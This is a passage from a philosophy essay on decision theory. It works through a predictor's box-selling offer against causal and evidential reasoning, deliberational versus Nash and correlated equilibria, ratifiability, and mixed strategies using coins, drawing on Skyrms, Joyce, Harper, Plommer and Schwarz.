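At equilibrium each box has a causal value of $0.69, but its conditional value is still −$0.25. To see how both can be right, suppose 1,600 buyers deliberate to equilibrium, and then 800 take one box and 800 take the other.

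| What the buyer takes | Buyers | Cases in which B1 is full |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 800 | 200 |
| B2 | 800 | 700 |
| Total | 1,600 | 900 |

If a stranger whose choice was unrelated to the seller's predictions bought B1 in all 1,600 cases, he would pay $1,600 and collect $2,700, a gain of about $0.69 per purchase. The 800 buyers who take B1 pay $800 and collect $600, an average loss of $0.25 each. Most of the money that makes B1 look attractive is in B1 when the buyer takes B2. The same holds for the buyers of B2, with the boxes reversed.

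So the causal value is the right price for someone whose choice is unrelated to the prediction. The buyer knows that his choice is related to it, but he doesn't yet know which half of the table he belongs to, and a causal reasoner uses only what he knows before he acts. Yet he can already know that he will join one of two groups and that both lose money on average.

The $0.69 depends on how the seller errs. If she never predicts that a purchaser will decline, her only mistakes about purchasers are about which box they will buy. Each box is then full with probability one half at equilibrium and has a causal value of $0.50. The $0.69 includes another 19 cents because it assumes a 12.5% chance that she expected no purchase and filled both boxes.

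A more accurate seller hardly changes the buyer's view of the deal. If she is right with probability a and her errors again fall equally on the other predictions, each box has a causal value of (5 − 3a)/4 dollars at equilibrium and a conditional value of 2 − 3a dollars. Against a perfect seller these are $0.50 and −$1. Joyce considers the same kind of change in Murder Lesion and accepts that the assassin should remain indifferent even if almost everyone who shoots has the lesion. He argues that people who shoot nearly always miss, but people who hold fire nearly always give up a certain hit. Applied to the seller's offer, this argument shows why the buyer should be indifferent between B1 and B2, but it is less persuasive as a reason to pay a perfect seller a dollar for one of them.

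### When deliberation leads to a Nash equilibrium

The buyer's final credences, one half on each box, match his strategy in the game's Nash equilibrium. Arntzenius reports a result from Skyrms's book that, under certain conditions, a game's deliberational equilibria are exactly its Nash equilibria. All the players must start with the same beliefs about everyone's acts and must initially treat those acts as independent. They must also know each other's rules for revising credences and use those rules to follow each other's deliberations.

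Independence means that learning about his own act gives a player no information about anyone else's. If we treat the other players' credences in their own acts as mixed strategies, the causal value of each of his acts is then its expected payoff against those strategies. When he reaches equilibrium, no act has a higher causal value than his average, so he gives credence only to best replies. If this is true of every player, none can gain by deviating alone.

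Arntzenius calls these strong assumptions, and the match can fail without them. *Local interactions and the dynamics of rational deliberation* extends Skyrms's model to players who interact locally and finds that their deliberations can settle on states that don't match any Nash equilibrium of the underlying game.

A predictor violates the independence condition from the start. At the buyer's equilibrium, the probability that he buys B1 and the seller predicted it is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If the two were independent, it would be 0.5 × 0.4375, or about 0.22. The seller also doesn't revise her credences as the buyer revises his. She made her prediction yesterday, and the terms of the offer fix how accurate it is.

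The theorem therefore can't explain why the buyer's credences match his Nash strategy. They match because the boxes are interchangeable, so any unique equilibrium must treat them alike. But his beliefs about the seller don't match her Nash strategy. He thinks there is a 12.5% chance that she predicted no purchase, a prediction she never makes in the Nash equilibrium.

### A correlation that survives advice

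Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows players' acts to be statistically dependent. It can be described using a referee who draws a combination of acts from a probability distribution that all the players know, then privately recommends to each player his own part of the combination. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player who hears his recommendation expects to gain by doing something else, provided the others follow theirs. Nash equilibria are the special case in which a player's recommendation tells him nothing about the recommendations to others.

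This resembles an idea from decision theory. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose an act that he would still prefer on the supposition that he had decided on it, and he called such acts ratifiable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise version. Write U(B | A) for the causal value of act B computed from the agent's beliefs on the supposition that he does A. Then A is ratifiable if

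U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

In a correlated equilibrium, every act the referee might recommend to a player passes this test, if we treat hearing the recommendation as having decided.

Suppose the referee recommends B1 to a buyer who faces a seller with a 75% hit rate. B1 is worth −$0.25 to him, and B2 is worth 0.875 × $3 − $1 = $1.625, so he would gain $1.875 by disobeying. He would also abandon a decision to decline, because each box would then be worth $1.625 to him. None of his acts is ratifiable, and the correlation the offer stipulates isn't a correlated equilibrium.

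The highest hit rate that passes the test is much lower. A buyer will follow a recommendation to take B1 only if the seller is at least as likely to have predicted B2 as B1, so the seller can be right in at most half of these cases. The same goes for B2, and the referee can never recommend declining. A seller who wants to predict correctly, or to make a profit, will follow a recommendation to predict a box only if the buyer is at least as likely to take that box as the other one. Both players will follow their recommendations only if all four combinations of box bought and box predicted are equally likely. So the Nash equilibrium, with its 50% hit rate, is also the only correlated equilibrium.

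Harper and some other philosophers have held that a rational agent may choose only ratifiable acts. This requirement would forbid every option in the seller's offer, including walking away. Joyce rejects it, and mentions an example by Anil Gupta in which it gives bad advice even though one act is ratifiable. In the example, people inclined to smoke cigars would be a little better off smoking cigarettes, and people inclined to smoke cigarettes would be a little better off smoking cigars, but either group would be much worse off not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off if they started. Only abstaining is ratifiable, yet someone with a strong urge to smoke would be foolish to abstain for that reason.

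Ratifiability also limits what the buyer can know about himself. Skyrms proves that an agent is certain to choose a ratifiable act if he knows that he will maximise causal value on his final beliefs and how he will break any tie. If all the players in a game know both things about themselves and have the same probabilities, they are in a correlated equilibrium.

Sometimes no act is ratifiable, as in Skyrms's Mean Demon case. The demon predicts which of two acts an agent will perform and, if he performs the predicted act, penalises him by 50 for one act or 100 for the other. An agent who faces this demon therefore can't have all of that self-knowledge. If he doesn't know how he will break ties, he can still know that he will maximise causal value, but only if he gives credence two thirds to the act with the smaller penalty and one third to the other, which makes their causal values equal.

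The buyer is in much the same position. If he knew he would break a tie by taking B1, he would know he was going to take B1, and the boxes would no longer be tied. So he can be in equilibrium only if he doesn't know how he will choose between them, even if a seller with his source code can find out.

Another approach keeps the correlation without the test. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* defines an equilibrium in which players may believe that their choices depend on each other probabilistically, and each player maximises conditional value. A buyer who follows this rule declines at a 75% hit rate, for the same reason an evidential buyer does.

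### Deliberating the correlation away

Some philosophers have hoped that deliberation would make evidential and causal decision theory agree. Ellery Eells argued that whatever lets a predictor foresee a rational agent's choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows his own beliefs and desires would then learn nothing more about the prediction from his act. From his point of view, the act and the prediction would no longer be correlated, so each act's conditional and causal values would be the same.

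Skyrms found that this needn't happen. In his model of Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner can get stuck almost certain that he will take one box, while the correlation partly remains. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, replies that this reasoner has stopped too soon. The acts may tie for the moment, but he may have more to learn while they are still correlated with the prediction. Huttegger adds a second process that keeps moving the probability of the million given one act towards its probability given the other. The evidential reasoner then ends up taking both boxes, wherever he starts and for a wide range of rules.

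If we apply this to the seller's offer, the evidential buyer loses his protection. Once he thinks that his act is no evidence about the prediction, the conditional value of each box equals its causal value, so he buys for the same reason as a causal buyer. But the seller is right 75% of the time whichever option the buyer chooses, and the buyer accepts this. If he deliberated until he no longer believed in the correlation, he would be giving up a true belief.

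Huttegger allows that deliberation may fail to remove the correlation if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can discover by introspection. He says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", because something besides his beliefs, his desires and his standard for evaluating acts influences his choice. The same is true of the causal buyer, whose reasons favor neither box over the other, so something else has to determine which one he takes.

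Skyrms also proved more generally that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation can make the two theories agree from every starting point. His proof uses a Nice Demon that never errs and rewards people for doing what it predicted. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Someone who becomes certain that he will do the first act thinks the second would get him nothing, so the second act's causal value is zero. But its conditional value stays at 2 throughout his deliberation.

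Neal (2026) reaches a different kind of agreement in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, arguing that only a predictor who simulates the chooser's thoughts could be nearly perfect, and that the chooser then couldn't tell whether he was the original or the simulation. Since the simulation's choice affects what goes into the box, even a causal reasoner should take one box. The proof that the buyer will buy assumes that his choice has no effect on the money, and a buyer who thought he might be the seller's simulation could likewise deny that assumption. But Neal also describes how a predictor could do moderately well from statistical patterns alone, and a buyer facing that kind of seller couldn't make this argument.

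Khan tests Huttegger's approach on Death in Damascus, in a version where survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo lowers the payoff by 1. Suppose the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the traveller stays and the probability that Death is there if she flees move towards each other at the same rate. If their sum starts above 0.9, an evidential traveller becomes certain that she will stay, and if it starts below 0.9, she becomes certain that she will flee. A causal traveller who deliberates as Joyce describes ends up with a credence in fleeing a little below one half. The evidential traveller can reach the same state only if the two processes in Huttegger's model run at just the right relative speeds along a suitable path. So Huttegger's method, which reconciles evidential and causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, doesn't generally do so when each act makes the other look better.

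### Whether the equilibrium is stable

The buyer's credences swing back and forth in the table because he revises them in large steps. Armendt notes that such swings don't occur in Death in Damascus if the traveller revises her credences continuously, and that with discrete steps she can still be sure of converging if the steps shrink over time. In the seller's offer, a buyer who moves slightly away from equilibrium has reason to move back. If his credences shift to 55% for B1 and 45% for B2, B1 is worth $0.59 and B2 $0.78, so he moves back towards B2.

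An equilibrium can attract nearby beliefs and still depend on exactly how we describe the problem. Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, call deliberation structurally unstable when the decision problem doesn't settle some of the deliberation's qualitative features. They use structural and decision instability to answer an argument against causal decision theory by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. Khan finds an example of structural instability in Death in Damascus. Once the correlation disappears, there is a line of equilibria at which staying and fleeing are equally good whatever the traveller expects to do. Small changes to the rule for revising credences can disturb these equilibria.

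The same thing would happen to a buyer who, after deliberating, no longer believed in the correlation and thought the seller was equally likely to have predicted either box. Every division of his credence between the boxes would be an equilibrium, and a slight suspicion that she had predicted B1 would move his credence entirely to B2. The correlation costs him money, but it also keeps his credences near one half. As long as he believes in it, a small change in a prize or in the seller's accuracy moves the equilibrium only a little.

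## Boxes of unequal value: where the two equilibria differ

Suppose the seller puts an extra $0.20 in B1 whatever she predicts. At 75% accuracy, the conditional value of buying B1 is now 0.25 × $3 + $0.20 − $1 = −$0.05, and for B2 it is still −$0.25. An evidential buyer declines because both purchases lose money on average. A causal buyer still buys, because at least one box always has a positive causal value. If p1 and p2 are his probabilities that she predicted B1 and B2, the causal values are 2.2 − 3p1 and 2 − 3p2 dollars. Since p1 + p2 can't exceed 1, these add up to at least $1.20, so at least one is $0.60 or more.

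The buyer's credences at the end of deliberation matched his strategy in the Nash equilibrium when the boxes were equal in value, but with the extra 20 cents they no longer do.

### Whose indifference sets the odds

The table below shows the buyer's new payoffs. It leaves out the prediction that he will decline, which the seller never makes in a Nash equilibrium.

| Buyer's strategy | Seller predicted B1 | Seller predicted B2 |
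|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.80 | $2.20 |
| Buy B2 | $2.00 | −$1.00 |
| Buy B1 or B2 with probability ½ each | $0.60 | $0.60 |

In equilibrium the buyer still takes each box with probability one half, even though B1 is now the better box. Let q be the probability that he takes B1. He expects 2 − 2.8q dollars if the seller predicted B1 and 3.2q − 1 dollars if she predicted B2. A seller who wants profit makes whichever prediction leaves him with less. If q is above one half, she always predicts B1, and he would do better to switch to B2. If q is below one half, she always predicts B2, and he would do better to switch to B1. So q must be one half, and he expects $0.60. The result is the same if she only wants to be right, since she then predicts whichever box he takes more often.

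The extra $0.20 changes the seller's mixture but not the buyer's. He gets it whenever he buys B1, whichever box she predicted, so she can't avoid paying it by predicting differently. If she predicts B1 with probability s, B1 is worth 2.2 − 3s dollars to him and B2 is worth 3s − 1, and these are equal when s = 3.2/6 ≈ 0.533. She withholds the $3 from B1 slightly more often than from B2, just enough to cancel the extra $0.20.

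A deliberating buyer has to make himself indifferent instead. Suppose that whenever the seller is wrong about a purchaser, she expected him to buy the other box. If his credence that he will buy B1 is c, the probability that she predicted B1 is 0.75c + 0.25(1 − c) = 0.25 + 0.5c. The boxes tie when this probability is 0.533, so

c = (0.533 − 0.25) / 0.5 ≈ 0.567.

| | Nash equilibrium | Deliberational equilibrium |
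|---|---|---|
| Probability that the buyer takes B1 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| Probability that the seller predicted B1 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| Causal value of either box | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 75% |

The buyer's probability in the first column depends on the seller's payoffs, and in the second it depends on his own. When he deliberates, he doesn't consider what she wants. He knows how often she is right, and his beliefs about her prediction change only when his beliefs about what he will do change. Each percentage point of confidence that he will buy B1 adds only half a point to the probability that she predicted it. To raise that probability from 50% to 53.3%, he therefore has to raise his confidence that he will buy B1 by twice as much.

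His credence also depends on her accuracy, which has no effect on his Nash strategy. If she is right with probability a, his credence that he will buy B1 is ½ + 0.0333/(2a − 1), which moves further from ½ as her accuracy falls. It is 0.542 at 90% accuracy and 0.667 at 60%, and at about 53.3% he is certain that he will buy B1.

The buyer's credence in buying B1 also depends on what "75% accurate" means. If the seller were right 75% of the time whichever box she predicted, rather than whichever box the buyer took, his credence would be 0.75 × 0.533 + 0.25 × 0.467 ≈ 0.517. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, finds the same sensitivity in a version of Murder Lesion, where the assassin's final credence in shooting is 0.6 if he holds fixed how likely the lesion is given each act, and 0.4 if he holds fixed how likely each act is with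 and without the lesion. Joyce leans towards the second method but has no principled argument against the first.

When the boxes have equal value, the two conditions are easy to confuse, because a probability of one half makes both the buyer and the seller indifferent at any accuracy above 50%. The conditions can also agree when the acts are unequal, if the players have identical payoffs, since the odds that make one player indifferent then do the same for the other. In an example that Harper takes from Reed Richter, two partners each get 10 if both choose the first option, 100 if they choose differently and −1,000 if both choose the second. Each expects the other to do as he does. Deliberation stops when each has a credence of about 0.924 in the first option.

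### The credences as coin weights

Suppose the buyer has a coin whose outcome the seller can't foresee, and he weights it to match his credences. Harper thinks something like this happens even without a coin. He argues that a person whose reasoning keeps returning him to the same credences has turned himself into a chance device with those odds, and carries out the corresponding mixed strategy if he is forced to choose. Khan likewise describes a deliberating causal reasoner who lets a chance device pick her act, with its odds set to the probabilities at which her deliberation stops.

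A seller who knows that the coin favours B1 will predict B1. The buyer can then expect

2 − 2.8 × 0.567 ≈ $0.41,

while an even coin guarantees him $0.60. He would even have a lower guarantee than he had before she added the 20 cents, when his credences and the best coin were both even and he could count on $0.50. But he can't see the problem from his own causal values. He thinks there is a 53.3% chance that she predicted B1, and on that belief every coin is worth $0.60.

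Harper's discussion of Death in Damascus contains the same gap. He adds 5 to the value of staying, since the man could visit his mother, and shows that tossing an even coin still gives the best guarantee, −47.5. He says deliberation would still stop at one half. But if the man is sure that Death has predicted him correctly and has credence x in staying, staying is worth 5 − 100x and leaving is worth −100(1 − x). These are equal at x = 0.525. If the man stayed with that probability, Death could wait in Damascus and hold him to about −49.9.

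Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, describes a game show that closely resembles the unequal offer. A host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees the contestant won't open, and she gets an extra $10 for opening box A. If she is sure that he is right, her deliberation stops at a credence of 0.55 in opening A. The pattern is the same in each case, taking Khan's predictor to be right 99% of the time:

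| Case | Equilibrium credence in the favoured act | Guarantee with an even coin | Guarantee with the credences as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer with an extra $0.20 in B1 | 0.567 (B1) | $0.60 | $0.41 |
| Plommer's game show | 0.550 (box A) | $55 | $50.50 |
| Harper's Death in Damascus | 0.525 (staying) | −47.5 | −49.9 |
| Khan's Death in Damascus | 0.551 (staying) | 4.5 | 4.04 |

Plommer does describe a host against whom the 0.55 coin is ratifiable. This host, who foresees only the coin's weights, puts the money in B if the weight on A is above 0.55, puts it in A if the weight is below 0.55, and randomises if it is exactly 0.55. But Plommer stipulates that threshold. A host who wanted to pay out as little as possible would switch at one half, and so would one who put the money in the box the contestant was less likely to open. Plommer's host is oddly generous to a contestant whose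 coin has a weight of 0.54 on A. He puts the $100 in A, so she can expect 0.54 × $110 = $59.40, which is more than the $55 she gets at 0.55. She couldn't ratify that coin, though, because if she supposed she had chosen it, she would rather open A for certain.

### What a restored tie leaves open

Oesterheld and Conitzer bring up unequal boxes for a different reason, which is to question whether a causal buyer would consider tossing a coin. He never strictly prefers a coin to both boxes, because the coin's causal value is an average of theirs, so he will consider tossing one only if the boxes have equal causal value. They point out that if B1 always holds an extra cent, it is no longer clear that the two values are equal. A buyer who thinks that both predictions are equally likely values B1 at $0.51, B2 at $0.50 and an even coin at $0.505. He therefore takes B1, and a seller who foresees this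 puts nothing in it except the extra cent.

One reply is that deliberation brings the boxes back to a tie, here at a credence of about 0.503 in buying B1. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that ratificationism, the view that an agent should choose a ratifiable act, can make the agent indifferent in this way even when the boxes are unequal.

But a tie only permits the buyer to toss a coin, and doesn't determine how he should weight it. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard finds it strange that, on the standard theory, any act in a mixed equilibrium, and any other lottery over the same acts, is as rational as the equilibrium mixture. Joyce's theory has the same consequence, since it allows the buyer to toss a coin with any bias once he has finished deliberating. If the buyer used his credences as the weights, he would give up about a cent of his guarantee when the extra prize is a cent,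 and about 19 cents when it is 20 cents.

To find the protective weights, the buyer has to ask what the seller would do if she knew them. The players in Skyrms's model of games ask this kind of question when they follow one another's deliberations, which *Dynamic Deliberation* calls updating by emulation. A buyer who reasoned this way would take the seller's payoffs into account, and his deliberation could settle only on an even mixture. But Skyrms's result requires him to treat her prediction as independent of his act, which he can't do.

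### The credences as beliefs

Arntzenius can say that the buyer was wrong to use his credences as the weights of a coin. On this reading, 0.567 is only how confident the buyer should be that he will take B1, so a coin weighted that way needn't protect him against a seller who knows the weights.

The figure 0.567 also makes sense as a belief. If 56.7% of buyers take B1 and the seller correctly predicts 75% of those who take each box, she predicts B1 for 53.3% of all buyers. A stranger whose choice was unrelated to her predictions would then do equally well with either box.

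This reading also avoids Plommer's main objection. Skyrms and Arntzenius value the buyer's undecided state at the average of his acts' causal values, which is $0.60 here. Plommer argues that this is the wrong value for a mixture if the predictor foresees the act it produces. He compares the case to betting on the species of two pets, Tom and Tim. They are brothers, so they are the same species, but their owner doesn't yet know whether they are cats or dogs. An even-money bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is one that he is a dog. But someone who agrees to bet on "dog" for Tim if Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, is certain to lose.

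The buyer's mixture selects his purchases in a similarly unfavourable way. If the seller is right about 75% of the purchases that come out of it, it is worth

0.567 × (−$0.05) + 0.433 × (−$0.25) ≈ −$0.14.

If he has adopted the mixture, however, buying either box outright has a causal value of $0.60. He would prefer that to the mixture, so the mixture isn't ratifiable. Plommer still thinks Arntzenius is right about the final credences, though he prefers Joyce's reasons for them. Plommer says that if decision theory evaluates only credences, as Arntzenius tentatively holds, then being right about them vindicates the whole theory. But he thinks Arntzenius must give up the aim of avoiding regret.

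Joyce draws on Robert Aumann's view that the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy are the other player's beliefs about him. On that view, the one half in the Nash equilibrium is the seller's credence that the buyer will take B1, and the 0.533 is the buyer's credence that she predicted B1. The buyer's credence about his own act, 0.567, doesn't appear in the Nash equilibrium. The two equilibria therefore don't contradict each other, but the buyer's credence about his own act can't substitute for the strategy that game theory recommends.

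Joyce wants to extend Aumann's interpretation to a person deliberating alone, but notes that there is then no other player to hold the beliefs. He suggests that the final probabilities measure how strongly the person is motivated towards each act. But a buyer with a coin can't work out how to weight it from the strength of his own motivation, because the weights that protect him depend on the seller's motives.

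A buyer without a coin gets no guidance on which box to take. Schwarz points out that if indecision consists only in having certain credences, the theory doesn't imply that a chance process resolves it. Nothing then ensures that the buyer takes B1 56.7% of the time. He could take B2 whenever he finished deliberating, so long as he didn't foresee this. When the boxes were equal, this made no difference to his average loss. With unequal boxes, he loses an average of 25 cents if he takes B2 and only five if he takes B1.

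## A buyer with a coin the seller cannot predict

Suppose the buyer can toss a fair coin for free. The seller may foresee that he will toss it, but not how it will land. If he buys B1 on heads and B2 on tails, he is playing the even mixture from the payoff matrix, which pays an average of $0.50 if she predicted either box and $2 if she predicted no purchase. The game theory teacher who read Oesterheld's announcement suggested this. The seller may still be right about 75% of purchases when the buyer chooses the box himself, but she can be right about at most half when he uses the coin.

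A thousand buyers who toss the coin can expect to gain at least $500 in total, while a thousand who choose a box themselves can expect to lose $250. The evidential reasoner declined to buy only because he had no coin. If he has one, he tosses it, because the conditional value of tossing is $0.50, compared with zero for declining and −$0.25 for buying either box outright.

The coin can be somewhat predictable and still be worth tossing. If the seller always predicts that the buyer will take one of the boxes, and his prediction matches the coin with probability m, the buyer expects 3(1 − m) − 1 = 2 − 3m dollars, which is positive as long as m is below two thirds. But some predictors could match the coin more often than that. Neal points out that a predictor who simulates someone's thoughts in detail must also simulate the surroundings, perhaps including any coins. *Can CDT rationalise the ex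 ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a variant of the offer in which the seller fills the boxes after watching a simulated copy of the buyer. If the buyer and the copy can randomise independently, the best plan, judged in advance, is to randomise between the boxes. If their coins always landed the same way, the buyer would pick the empty box every time.

### Why a causal reasoner need not toss it

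Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a causal reasoner never strictly prefers the coin, because its causal value is the average of the two boxes' values. When B1 was worth $0.50 to the deliberating buyer and B2 was worth $1.25, a coin would have been worth $0.875, so he would have taken B2.

Further deliberation brings the boxes to a tie. To keep the figures simple, suppose from here on that the seller's mistakes about purchasers always name the other box, and that she is equally likely to name either box when she foresees a toss. The values at equilibrium are then:

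| Act | Causal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 outright | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Buy B2 outright | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Toss the coin | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 |

Let t be the buyer's credence that he will toss, and suppose he divides the rest of his credence evenly between the boxes. The probability that the seller predicted B1 is one half whatever t is, so the first three acts remain tied at a causal value of $0.50. But an onlooker who shared his credences would expect him to make 0.50t − 0.25(1 − t) = 0.75t − 0.25 dollars, which ranges from a loss of 25 cents if he is sure not to toss to a gain of 50 cents if he is sure to toss. His deliberation can stop at any value of t from 0 to 1.

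So a buyer can follow causal decision theory and never use the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who settles ties alphabetically. He takes B1, and a seller who knows his habit leaves B1 empty. The boxes stay tied only if the buyer doesn't know his own habit, but the seller can still know it. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, defends causal decision theory against a related case by Ahmed. In that case, the man in Damascus can toss an unpredictable coin for a small fee, and a causal reasoner who thinks the two cities equally dangerous won't pay it.

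A causalist can reply that game theorists accept the same indifference. In the game's Nash equilibrium, B1, B2 and the coin are equally good for the buyer, and few people think this refutes game theory. But in that equilibrium the buyer loses nothing by being indifferent, because the seller's mixture doesn't depend on what the buyer does. If he took B1 every time against a seller who really was mixing evenly, he would still gain 50 cents on average, whereas against a seller who can predict him he would lose 25 cents on average.

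Game theorists also favor tossing the coin because it gives the buyer the best guarantee, whatever he believes about the seller. A causal reasoner could use this to break the tie without giving up any causal value. He could even know in advance that he would toss, since expecting to toss doesn't make either box look better than the other. But causal decision theory doesn't require this tie-breaker, and the buyer who breaks ties alphabetically violates none of its rules.

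### Harper's argument for the mixture

Harper adds a requirement that does favour the coin. He thinks an agent should first rule out every act that isn't ratifiable, then choose whichever of the rest has the highest causal value.

Tossing the fair coin is ratifiable because, once the buyer has decided to toss it, each box is worth $0.50, the same as the coin. Buying either box outright is not ratifiable, and neither is declining. A biased coin is not ratifiable either if the seller can foresee the bias and responds to it. If a coin picks B1 60% of the time, she predicts B1, and the coin is worth 2 − 3 × 0.6 = $0.20, while buying B2 outright is worth $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that the even mixture is the only ratifiable option for a buyer who can randomise unpredictably. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the same result for matching pennies between players who can predict each other.

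The argument works only if the buyer thinks that a seller who foresees a toss is equally likely to name either box. If he thought she always named B1 in that case, he would rather buy B2 than toss the coin, so the argument would fail even for a fair coin.

Harper also uses mixtures to defend the ratifiability requirement against the charge that it can give silly advice. In a shell game that he takes from Skyrms, a very good predictor has foreseen which of three shells the player will choose:

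| Player's choice | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable unmixed choice, and it pays at most ten cents. It has the highest causal value only if the player is more than 99.86% sure that the predictor foresaw it. Otherwise, Harper says, deliberation ends with the player divided between the other two shells. If the predictor never errs, the credences are two thirds for shell 2 and one third for shell 3, which makes each worth $73.33. Harper argues that the corresponding mixture is ratifiable and looks like the rational choice. He thinks the ratifiability requirement is no more defective for needing mixtures than the rule that solutions to zero-sum games must be equilibria.

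A buyer with neither a coin nor anything that works like one has no ratifiable act. Harper calls such cases "genuinely pathological" and accepts that causal decision theory makes no recommendation in them. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't accept this, because they want a theory that also works for agents who expect to be somewhat predictable.

Joyce would let the buyer toss the coin, but would also let him buy either box without tossing, since he doesn't count ratifiability in an act's favor. Allowing both is harder to accept here than in Murder Lesion, because buyers who toss average 75 cents more than buyers who choose for themselves, and all of them can work this out in advance. Both groups face one full box and one empty one, so those who choose for themselves can't reply, as people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem do, that the others had more money in front of them.

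### Indecision as a coin

Schwarz also favours ratifiability but thinks the buyer may not need a coin. He argues that the buyer can't rationally decide on either box or on declining, and so should remain undecided. Schwarz treats indecision as a state of mind that eventually causes an act, as a decision does, though which act it causes seems to the agent a matter of chance. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an evidential reasoner who declines.

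*Dicing with death*, a post on Schwarz's blog about Ahmed's case, distinguishes Death's ability to foresee a coin toss from his ability to foresee what an undecided person will end up choosing. The seller could likewise foresee both, only one or the other, or neither, which gives four versions of her offer. In the table, she is right 75% of the time about whatever she can foresee and 50% of the time about whatever she can't.

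| What the seller can foresee | Remain undecided between the boxes | Toss the coin | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| How the coin lands | $0.50 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| How indecision ends | −$0.25 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Both | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |

The first two rows change the terms of the original offer. In the original, the seller is right about 75% of all purchases, including any that result from indecision, so the buyer can't make the profit Schwarz describes.

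In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz says that the problem has no equilibrium if the seller can foresee how indecision ends and the buyer has no coin. An undecided buyer can expect to lose 25 cents, yet he thinks each box is full with probability one half, so buying either one has a causal value of $0.50. He would rather decide, but as soon as he decides on one box he prefers the other. Schwarz explains that Skyrms's model avoids this result only because Skyrms values indecision at the average of the acts' causal values. An unpredictable coin restores an equilibrium, since the buyer can be certain that he will toss it and still have no reason to do anything else.

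Schwarz isn't sure what to say about problems without equilibria. Every option may be forbidden, decision theory may have no verdict, it may be indeterminate which options are permissible, or there may be a backup rule for choosing among unstable options. He finds a backup rule tempting in a version of Death in Damascus where Death always foresees how indecision ends but is right about only 60% of outright decisions. Deciding on either city gives the man a 40% chance of survival, and staying undecided gives him none. Schwarz also thinks that declining the seller's offer is intuitively better than buying a box. An evidential reasoner would decline, but Schwarz doesn't say what rule would lead a causal reasoner to do the same.

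The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, commenting on Schwarz's post, warned against treating indecision as one more option. If the seller's offer included an option called "remain undecided", worth −$0.25 whichever box she predicted, Skyrms's model would still have an equilibrium with credence one half on each box and none on the new option. But having those credences seems to be the same as being undecided, so the theory would both require the buyer to end up undecided and forbid it. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't a further option, but thinks it can still be the solution to a problem, and that its value must reflect what the predictor can foresee.

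### Plommer's objection to mixed decisions

Plommer used an argument about two pets, Tom and Tim, to show that a mixture can be worth less than the average of its parts. Plommer turns this into a general objection by distinguishing predictors who foresee only the probabilities in a mixture from predictors who foresee the act it produces. Mixed decisions succeed against the first kind of predictor, but Plommer argues that their defenders have miscalculated expected utility against the second.

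Write U(B | A), as before, for the causal value of B on the supposition that the buyer does A. If he adopts a mixture that gives B1 probability p, and the seller foresees the resulting purchase 75% of the time, the mixture is worth

p × U(B1 | B1) + (1 − p) × U(B2 | B2).

Buying B1 outright, given the same beliefs, is worth

p × U(B1 | B1) + (1 − p) × U(B1 | B2).

The difference is in the last term. Supposing he takes B2, B2 is worth −$0.25 and B1 is worth $1.25. At p = ½, the mixture is therefore worth −$0.25, while B1 is worth ½ × (−$0.25) + ½ × $1.25 = $0.50. Plommer proves that every mixture fails in this way when there are two acts, neither is ratifiable, and the agent's beliefs about the prediction given each act don't depend on which mixture he adopts.

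Switching to another mixture doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the seller predicts perfectly and the buyer has settled on a mixture that gives B1 probability p. Plommer assumes that giving an act more weight would never stop an agent from performing it. On that assumption, changing the probability to q would change which box the buyer purchases with probability |p − q|, and he would find the $3 only if his purchase changed. The change therefore has an expected value of 3|p − q| − 1 dollars. Starting from 0.5, moving to 0.6 gives −$0.70, and buying either box outright gives $0.50. Whatever p is, the buyer does best to buy one box outright, but neither box is ratifiable.

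These points count against the idea that being evenly divided protects a buyer as well as tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't foresee. They don't count against tossing such a coin. Plommer thinks it is incoherent to suppose both that a predictor can foresee a person's acts and that the person can make those acts independent of the prediction by mixing. A commenter on the forum made a similar point about random number generators. If the predictor can foresee the generator's output, using it changes nothing, and if she can't, she can't be 99% accurate about choices made with it. So the coin lets the buyer escape only by changing the offer to one in which the seller can't reliably predict the buyer's choice.

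Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account because it gives a different reason for ending deliberation in a tie, namely that a rational agent should believe he will do what has the highest causal value. The buyer who thought B2 was best began with credence 0.6 in B1, 0.2 in B2 and 0.2 in declining, so he thought it 80% likely that he would do something else. Revising his credences until the boxes tie removes that conflict without appealing to regret.

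But Plommer thinks Joyce is wrong to allow mixtures as well as unmixed acts. Against a seller who foresees the purchase, a mixture has a lower causal value than either box, so the buyer may take B1 or B2 but may not mix. He may also find it hard to take either box. As his hand moves towards B1, he becomes more confident that he will buy it, and B2 starts to look better. Plommer thinks the buyer could either keep his even credences until the choice is irrevocable, which Plommer finds implausible, or go through with a purchase he has come to think is the wrong one.

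### Whether causal decision theory includes the coin

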